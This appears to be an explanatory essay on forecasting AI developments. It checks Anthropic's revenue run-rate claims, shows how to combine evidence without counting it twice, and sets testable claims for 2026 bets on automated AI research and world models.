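None of these laws requires a company to publish how it divides its researchers or computing between projects. The disclosures they require are most useful for showing when a capability appeared or confirming that a model exists. A rise in reported incidents would be hard to interpret, since it could come from more capable models, wider use or stricter reporting.

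### Checking Anthropic's run rate

A run rate scales recent revenue up to a full year. In September, Anthropic (2025) put its run rate at about $1 billion at the start of the year and over $5 billion by August. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark* quotes the company's later figure of about $9 billion for the end of 2025. But Anthropic's revenue for the whole year was $4.59 billion, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO*. Someone who mistook the $9 billion run rate for annual revenue might suspect that Anthropic had nearly doubled the true figure.

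The two numbers measure different things. The year's revenue includes the small sales of January, while the run rate at the end of December assumes that a whole year will be like the last few weeks. If the rate grew smoothly and exponentially from $1 billion to $9 billion, the year's revenue would be its average over the year:

$$\frac{9-1}{\ln 9} \approx 3.6 \text{ billion dollars}$$

Anthropic booked about a quarter more than that, so its accounts don't contradict its claims. Growth was faster early in the year, which explains part of the difference. Including August's $5 billion run rate in the calculation, as an end-of-month figure, raises the expected revenue to $3.9 billion. Rounding and a different method of calculating the run rate could explain some of the rest.

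The annual total is a weak test because, if the run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion without ever falling, the year's revenue could be almost anything between those figures. It would be close to $1 billion if all the growth came in late December, and close to $9 billion if it came in early January. Shorter periods are a much better test. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives revenue for the first half of 2025, and *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (ABC Color, 2026) gives it for the third quarter and the first nine months. Subtracting the nine-month figure from the annual total gives revenue for the fourth quarter.

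| Period in 2025 | Booked revenue | The same, scaled to a year | Anthropic's run-rate claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | $1.16 billion | $2.3 billion | About $1 billion at the start |
| Third quarter | $1.38 billion | $5.5 billion | Over $5 billion by August |
| Fourth quarter | $2.05 billion | $8.2 billion | About $9 billion at the end |

The claims fit the revenue figures well. Revenue grew by 48 percent from the third quarter to the fourth. If it kept growing at that pace within the fourth quarter, the last 28 days of December would give a run rate of about $9.3 billion.

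The prospectus defines Anthropic's run rate as usage fees from the last 28 days multiplied by 13, plus monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12 (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). If customers paid $400 million in usage fees over 28 days and $100 million in monthly subscriptions, the run rate would be $6.4 billion. One unusually busy month can therefore raise the run rate a great deal.

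At the end of October 2026, Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion, while its annualized third-quarter revenue was $68 billion. Part of the gap reflects growth after the quarter ended. Ehsan calculates that the run rate rose by about 14 percent in October. Anthropic states in the filing that nobody has independently verified the run rate, and that the figure can include money from customers later found to have broken the company's rules. The company also expects growth to slow, perhaps sharply.

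### Combining signals without counting them twice

Different records can support the same claim, and likelihood ratios offer a way to combine them. The forecaster first converts her starting probability $p$, or prior, to odds by dividing it by $1-p$. She then multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of each independent signal:

$$\text{new odds} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times L_1 \times L_2$$

A prior probability of 20 percent corresponds to odds of 0.25. Two independent signals with likelihood ratios of 3 and 2 raise the odds to 1.5, or a probability of 60 percent. If the second signal just repeats the first, its ratio is 1 rather than 2, and the odds rise only to 0.75, or 43 percent.

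Most pairs of signals partly overlap. In the earlier example, investors fund 60 percent of the methods that would work and 20 percent of the others, so a funding round has a ratio of 3. Suppose that after a round, 95 percent of companies with working methods hire quickly, but so do 90 percent of the others, because both groups have money to spend. Without a round, 20 percent of each group hire quickly.

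In this example, 65 percent of companies with working methods hire quickly, compared with 34 percent of the others, so the ratio is about 1.9 for someone who hasn't heard about the funding round. Someone who has heard about it should use the rates among companies that raised a round, 95 and 90 percent, which give a ratio of about 1.06. Multiplying the round's ratio of 3 by 1.9 would raise a prior of 20 percent to 59 percent, while multiplying it by 1.06 gives the correct answer, 44 percent.

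Forecasters often count these signals twice:

| Signals | Why they overlap |
|---|---|
| A funding round and the hiring that follows | The round pays for the new staff |
| A cloud company's spending and a chip maker's sales | They can be two sides of one purchase |
| A job posting and a visa filing | Both can be for the same job |
| Several newspapers' figures for one company | They may all come from one filing or news agency |
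| A company's announcement and a data-centre database | The database may have relied on the announcement |
| Epoch's power and cost estimates for one site | Epoch calculates the cost from the power |

The two figures in the last row overlap completely. Epoch assumes that each gigawatt of computer power costs $38 billion and multiplies that by the 237 megawatts at Omaha to get $9.0 billion, so the dollar figure can't be used to confirm the megawatt figure.

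A second record is most useful when it would probably look different if the first were wrong. Satellite images are a good check on a construction announcement because they show whether the cooling towers are there, whatever the company claims. Missing evidence should lower the estimate. If an empty site is half as likely when a project is on schedule as when it is late, seeing one reduces a 60 percent chance of on-time completion to 43 percent.

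### A procedure for testing a forecast

A forecast that OpenAI will start selling its consumer device soon shows how to use the records in practice.

1. **State the claim and the date.** "OpenAI will deliver its first consumer device to paying customers in the United States by 30 June 2027" is a claim that others can check. "OpenAI is becoming a hardware company" isn't.
2. **Name what would count against it.** In February 2026 OpenAI told the court in the iyO case that it wouldn't ship the device before the end of February 2027. A later date in another sworn statement would count against the forecast. So would the lack of a radio licence in early June, since the Federal Communications Commission has to authorise wireless devices before companies can sell them to the public.
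3. **Weigh independent records.** Job postings for camera engineers and news of a manufacturer may both reflect the same internal schedule, so they shouldn't count as two full signals. An authorisation from the commission would add more, because OpenAI would need a nearly finished device to get one.
4. **Record the forecast.** Write down the probability, the date, the reasons and the version of each document, and don't edit them later. If new evidence arrives, add a new forecast below the old one.
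5. **Score it.** A common method is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 60 percent scores 0.16 if OpenAI delivers on time and 0.36 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

A forecaster can learn very little from one score, since a sensible forecast of 60 percent should fail four times in ten. After fifty forecasts, she can check whether about 60 percent of the events she rated at 60 percent happened. She can also compare her average score with that of someone who ignored money and hiring and extended past trends.

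## Two bets of 2026: automated AI research and world models

A forecast about a product is easier to score than one about a research direction, because a company either ships the product or doesn't. A forecaster predicting the success of a research direction has to define success herself.

Automated AI research and world models both attracted large investments and well-known researchers in 2026. In automated AI research, AI systems design, run and interpret AI experiments. A world model predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions, and usually learns this from video. Many of the new companies in both areas are neolabs.

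### Four counts of neolabs

*The Economist* counted 29 neolabs founded over two years, which had raised a combined $23 billion, according to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* Fewer than 35 percent, or at most ten companies, had released a commercial product. Slightly more than half had published code, often as a research demonstration. Singh doesn't give *The Economist*'s definition of a neolab, and other counts differ widely.

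| Who counted | Neolabs | Money raised | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist* | 29 | $23 billion | Companies founded over two years |
| Radical Ventures | More than 40 | $40 billion | Three years |
| Leonis Capital | 119 | $94.3 billion | Since 2024 |
| VC Cafe | 10 | $11.6 billion | Latest large rounds only |

The venture firm Radical Ventures invests in neolabs, so it has an interest in making the category look important. Leonis Capital is also a venture firm, and its report appears in Chinese in 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026). Ámbito's *Neolabs* gives the count by VC Cafe, an Israeli investor.

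*The Economist*'s list and Leonis's longer one both average about $790 million per company. Longer lists usually add smaller companies, which lowers the average, so Leonis has probably included some very large recipients that *The Economist* left out. According to Singh, Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has alone raised $8 billion, equal to more than a third of *The Economist*'s total.

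All these sums are small compared with the large companies' capital expenditure. *The Economist*'s $23 billion works out to $11.5 billion a year, or 1.6 percent of the roughly $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026. Leonis's total comes to about $35 billion a year, still less than 5 percent. The comparison is rough, since much of the capital expenditure doesn't pay for research.

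Neolab funding is therefore nearly useless for forecasting how fast AI will progress, but it is better evidence of which methods some researchers think the large laboratories are neglecting.

### How investors price a company without results

Leonis compares neolabs with biotechnology companies, which also need years of funding before anyone knows whether their main idea works. But a biotechnology company has to pass a fixed series of clinical trials, and investors can reprice it after each one. Neolabs have no such series, and according to Leonis, their investors look instead at who the founders are, who has agreed to join them, and how many other investors want to take part. A popular round can then justify a higher price in the next, which is how an informational cascade starts.

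Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* describes Ben Spector, a 25-year-old doctoral student who had no product idea when he approached investors. His company, Flapping Airplanes, aims to train and run models with less data and computing. It raised $180 million in January 2026, and Ámbito reports that it has since raised another $1 billion, still without a product on sale.

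The same investors also back many of these companies. Palazzolo reports in *Why Nvidia Keeps Backing Would-Be Competitors to OpenAI* that Nvidia provided $800 million of the $2 billion that Reflection AI raised in October 2025. Nvidia has also invested in Safe Superintelligence, Flapping Airplanes and several of the companies below. Like other suppliers, it is mainly betting on demand for computing, so its participation in five funding rounds is weak evidence that the methods being funded will work.

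### Closed rounds and reported talks

A closed funding round gives a company money to spend, but talks can collapse or end at a different price, and the people who leak them may want to attract other bidders.

| Company | Direction | Deal | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery Loop | Automated research | $1.2 billion | Closed; announced 2 December 2026 |
| Noeri | Automated research, in part | $110 million | Raised; announced 16 November 2026 |
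| AMI Labs | World models | $1.03 billion | Raised in March 2026 |
| Emulate | World models | Up to $700 million | In talks, 17 September 2026 |
| General Intuition | World models | About $300 million | In talks, 18 June 2026 |
| World Labs | World models | $8.2 billion in AMD shares | Purchase agreed in September 2026; due to close by the end of the year |

The deals in the last column total more than $11 billion, but companies had definitely raised only about $2.3 billion of that for research. The AMD shares will go to World Labs' owners.

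### Discovery Loop

Jeff Dean was Google's chief scientist until August 2026, when he left to found Discovery Loop with three long-standing colleagues, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. The company wants to automate the cycle of proposing a hypothesis, running an experiment, evaluating the result and learning from it. It will start with machine learning and will use its systems for its own research before selling them. Dean (2026) announced in *Our Seed Round* that the company had raised $1.2 billion from Radical Ventures, Khosla Ventures, Alphabet and others, including more than 200 individuals.

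The lead investor committed before the company had any results. Jacobs, of Radical Ventures, announced the firm's investment in the week of the launch and said the founders had presented their slides only a few weeks earlier. The firm cited as reasons for investing the founders' record and the idea of running thousands of experiments in parallel. Investors who joined in the autumn may have seen early experiments, but Dean doesn't describe what the company showed them.

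However, the founders had relevant results from their old employer. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and improve programs, had sped up one part of the training of Google's Gemini models, cutting total training time by 1 percent. Investors therefore funded Discovery Loop after a modest result at Google, before the company had any results of its own.

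By December the company had 43 employees and had run more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops", in which AI agents try to improve its models and infrastructure. That is about 42 loops a day since the launch, but the count is of little use without a success rate. If 50 of the loops had each cut training time by 1 percent, and the savings could be combined, training would take about 40 percent less time, compared with 1 percent less if only one loop had done so.

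Dean also claims that each employee is at least ten times as productive as people at other organisations he knows. Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026) notes that the company gave no data to support this. Inc. Russia notes that no evidence yet shows the company's system can develop stronger models on its own.

The founders may also have had other reasons for leaving Google. According to Infobae, Alphabet reorganised its AI division on the day Discovery Loop launched, and the main version of its latest Gemini model was already late. Dean and his colleagues may have left partly because they disliked the changes. Alphabet's investment is similarly ambiguous. Alphabet knew the founders' work better than any other investor did, but a stake could also be a cheap way to benefit from people it had just lost.

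### Noeri and OpenAI

Noeri is working on a more modest version of the idea. *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI* (Dina, 2026) describes a system that studies a company's data and changes the instructions, tools and models it uses for a task. A person approves each change. The founders, Stanford professors Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin, also want the system to form scientific hypotheses and run experiments. Choi told Bloomberg that the idea came partly from work with a Stanford microbiology and immunology team, in which a small AI that had learned to use other models beat GPT-5. This investment therefore also followed a result, but the result was about using existing models more cheaply and is poor evidence that AI can replace researchers.

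OpenAI has the most specific target. In September 2026 it said it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also said it already had, by its own measurements, an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People choose the priorities. The Information had reported in July that an OpenAI researcher considered GPT-5.6 better at AI research than most human interns.

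A public target from a frontier laboratory is good evidence of direction, since OpenAI has seen its own unreleased models and would be embarrassed to miss the date by much. It is weaker evidence of pace, because an ambitious date helps with recruiting and even well-informed companies can misjudge timing, as Ford did when it promised driverless cars by 2021.

The idea was already popular with other investors before Discovery Loop's backers invested. In January, Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) reported that Richard Socher, the head of You.com, was raising hundreds of millions of dollars for a start-up in this area. Periodic Labs, which wants to automate scientific research, had launched with $300 million the previous September.

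A forecaster can reasonably treat these as separate signals about automated AI research:

- **The four founders' departure from Google.** The $1.2 billion, the thousands of job applications and the famous individual investors all followed from it, so they add little.
- **OpenAI's target.** OpenAI made its decision with different information and its own budget.
- **Anthropic's index of how much research its models lead, with METR's assessment.** Anthropic supplied the data for both, so they count as one signal, though METR's check makes it a stronger one.

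Noeri adds a little to the list because its founders came from a university, but customers may want its product even if AI never becomes good at research.

### Technical evidence on automated research

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best independent evidence for the bet, because it attributes most of the current speed-up to AI. Mathematics provides further evidence. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and that Anthropic then shortened the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If other mathematicians confirm that the proof establishes what it claims to, AI can contribute to the most difficult research.

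But a mathematician took part, and proofs are unusually suitable for automation because a computer can check each step quickly. Testing whether a new training method works at large scale, by contrast, can take weeks and millions of dollars.

The evidence against the bet comes mostly from more ordinary work, such as the research tasks on which Ramez Naam saw no improvement. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's agents needed human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. An agent that needs help every few hours can be very useful, but a laboratory can't leave it alone to run a research programme.

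Sceptics have a strong argument that the cost of experiments will limit automated research. If agents propose a hundred times as many ideas but the laboratory can afford to test only twice as many, the extra ideas help only if agents are also better than people at choosing which to test. Agents do best when they can measure success quickly and try again, but researchers often have to decide what is worth measuring, and nobody has a way to score that decision.

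The shortage of computing is worse for a new company. If Discovery Loop spent its $1.2 billion at the rate Anthropic spent on research computing in the first half of 2026, the money would last about five weeks. Dean writes that the company already runs experiments at a scale comparable with that of much larger organisations. Even so, it can't keep up with a frontier laboratory for long unless its experiments are far more productive than the laboratory's.

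FutureSearch, a forecasting company, makes a related objection. It examined six neolabs, including Discovery Loop, and expects three of them not to reach the frontier until the mid to late 2030s. It asks how they can compete when Google, Meta and xAI are struggling to keep up. This is a strong argument against expecting a neolab to lead, but not against automated research itself, which OpenAI or Anthropic could achieve first.

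In GeekWire, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni compares these start-ups to earlier ones that had celebrity founders but no product, and failed. He considers those a better parallel than the internet companies of the late 1990s, which had products but bad business models. But a few memorable failures aren't enough to estimate a failure rate, and they leave out the larger successes that a boom can also produce.

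### A claim about automated research

The claim should concern research that people outside the company can check. One possibility is:

> By 31 December 2027, an AI system will have found a way to train a language model to a given level of performance with at least 20 percent less computation than the best published method. People may set the goal and the budget, but the system must choose, run and interpret the experiments. A team with no financial tie to the developer will have confirmed both the reduction and the system's role.

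Comparing the result with the best published method prevents a company from counting improvements to its own inefficient software. The 20 percent threshold is a judgement, but it should be large enough to rule out luck in a single training run. The outside team needs to see the system's records to tell whether a person chose the important experiment.

A company might want to keep such a valuable method secret, so the claim allows an evaluator such as METR to confirm the result without publishing the method, as long as it publishes its conclusion.

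If nobody has confirmed such a result by the end of 2027, the flow of money and talent in 2026 suggested too early a date. A higher count of loops, a larger productivity multiple or a success rate that the company calculated itself wouldn't change that conclusion. Nor would a 20 percent saving that researchers found with an agent's help, though it would be valuable. OpenAI's own target runs three months longer, so a forecaster should score it separately.

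### The companies betting on world models

Supporters hope that world models will let AI systems practise in simulated surroundings before they act in real ones. Robot developers already use simulations, but someone has to build the objects and arrange the scenes by hand. A world model could generate a warehouse from a written description and predict what happens when a robot reaches for a box.

World Labs has the longest public record of the companies in the table. Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of the ImageNet collection of labelled images, co-founded it in 2024. The Indian Express' *Why AMD is buying World Labs* reports that it raised $230 million within four months and another $1 billion in February 2026, for a total of $1.23 billion. The second sum came after it launched its first commercial product, Marble, in late 2025. Marble turns text, images and other material into 3D scenes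 that users can download. Marble is better evidence than a presentation, but World Labs hasn't shown that it makes robots more capable.

AMD's agreement to buy World Labs may be weaker evidence of confidence in world models than it seems. IT-Online's *AMD to acquire World Labs to advance AI compute* (2026) reports that AMD wants to understand how AI models are changing so that it can design better chips. It could benefit from that knowledge even if world models never control a robot.

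AMD also knew World Labs well. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion*, AMD had invested in the February round, and World Labs had been running part of its model on AMD's chips. The investment, the chip sales and the purchase are all decisions by one company. But AMD had seen the technology in use, so its opinion deserves more weight than that of an investor who had only read about it. The purchase could also help world models in the hardware lottery, if AMD designs chips that suit them.

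Emulate's founders, Jack Parker-Holder, Matthew McGill and Philip Ball, all worked on world models at Google DeepMind. Parker-Holder was one of the main researchers behind Genie 3, which generates interactive 3D environments from a written prompt. Dina (2026), in *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*, notes that the *Financial Times* put the company's value before the new investment at $3.7 billion, while Bloomberg reported $3 billion. Investors would be committing money after the founders' work at Google but before any results from Emulate. The founders' departure in August is fair evidence of where AI is heading, but the three left together, around the time of the reorganisation in which Dean also left.

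General Intuition trains agents on an unusual dataset, about two billion video game clips a year from Medal, the clip-sharing service it grew out of. *General Intuition raising $300M for AI trained on gaming data* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company turned down a $500 million offer from OpenAI before raising $134 million in its first round. The offer may be the most informative signal in the company's history, because OpenAI has its own researchers to judge what the data is worth. It is evidence that video of people acting in an environment is useful for training AI. It is weaker evidence that such video is useful for robots, because OpenAI could have wanted the data for a video generator or for agents that use computers.

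Odyssey has worked in the same direction with much less money. Its founders, Oliver Cameron and Jeff Hawke, came from driverless car companies, and it had raised $27 million by the end of 2024. In May 2025 it let the public try a model that generates video a fraction of a second at a time while the viewer moves through the scene. A forecaster who looked only at billion-dollar rounds would have missed that demonstration.

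Yann LeCun's decision to start AMI Labs reflects a more independent judgement. He set out a plan for AI based on world models in 2022, when he worked at Meta and had no company of his own to promote. He believed that language models alone wouldn't reach human-level intelligence long before investors began to like that view. But he has held it for years while language models kept improving, so his starting a company in 2026 is weak evidence that world models are about to succeed.

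LeCun and Li both invested in Discovery Loop as individuals. They evidently don't think a bet on world models can succeed only if automated research fails, though they may have invested very little.

### What world models can and can't predict

The most relevant evidence for the robotics case comes from Meta, LeCun's former employer. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot video. The model predicts the main features of what will happen next instead of every pixel. They used it to control robot arms in two laboratories where they had collected no training data. Given pictures of the goal, the arms picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place in 65 to 80 percent of attempts. LeCun was one of the researchers, so the result isn't independent of his company, AMI Labs,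 but Meta published it before the company raised its money.

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues found a serious weakness in a different kind of model, the video generator. They trained generators on simple simulations of balls that rolled, collided or flew through the air. The generators were very accurate for speeds and sizes within the range of their training data, but failed outside it. Larger models and more data of the same kind hardly helped. The generators seemed to copy the most similar training example instead of applying a general law of motion.

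Sceptics point out that a video can look right while getting weight, friction or grip wrong, and a robot that has practised with the wrong friction will drop things. Internet videos also don't record how hard someone squeezed an object. Small errors can accumulate too. If a model has a 99 percent chance of predicting each second correctly, and any error spoils the rest, it has a 55 percent chance of getting through a minute and a 0.2 percent chance of getting through ten.

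Supporters can answer that a robot doesn't have to predict ten minutes ahead. It can plan a second or two, act, look at the real scene and plan again, which stops errors from building up. This is a good answer for a robot that uses a world model to choose its next move, but it is less convincing for one that practices only inside the model, where there are no real observations to correct the errors.

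Sceptics can also point to who is buying world models. Inc. Russia reports that Reactor, an Nvidia-backed start-up that runs world models for other companies, considers robotics one of its main opportunities. But the customers it lists are Hollywood studios, advertising platforms and streaming services. They want scenes that look convincing, so a company can earn a lot from them without simulating friction accurately.

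### A claim about world models

A forecast that "world models will succeed" could come true through video games alone, so the claim should name the use that is in doubt:

> By 31 December 2027, a team with no financial stake in the developer will have published a test comparing robots trained in a learned world model with the same robots trained in a conventional simulator, using the same real-world data for both. The robots trained in the world model will succeed at unfamiliar physical tasks at least 10 percentage points more often.

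The comparison matters because robots may improve for other reasons, such as better hands or more recordings of people doing the task. The test also needs many attempts. Suppose one group of robots succeeds 60 percent of the time and the other 70 percent. With 50 attempts each, the margin of error on the difference is about 19 points, so the 10-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 400 attempts each, the margin falls to about 7 points, so the forecaster should require at least that many.

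If no independent team has published such a test by the end of 2027, the 2026 funding will have been a false signal of progress in robots by that date, though the direction could still be right, as with driverless cars. Whether or not AMD's purchase closes shouldn't affect the score. If regulators block it, it will be over competition or national security, and if it closes, AMD will have acquired a research team whose main idea still needs testing.
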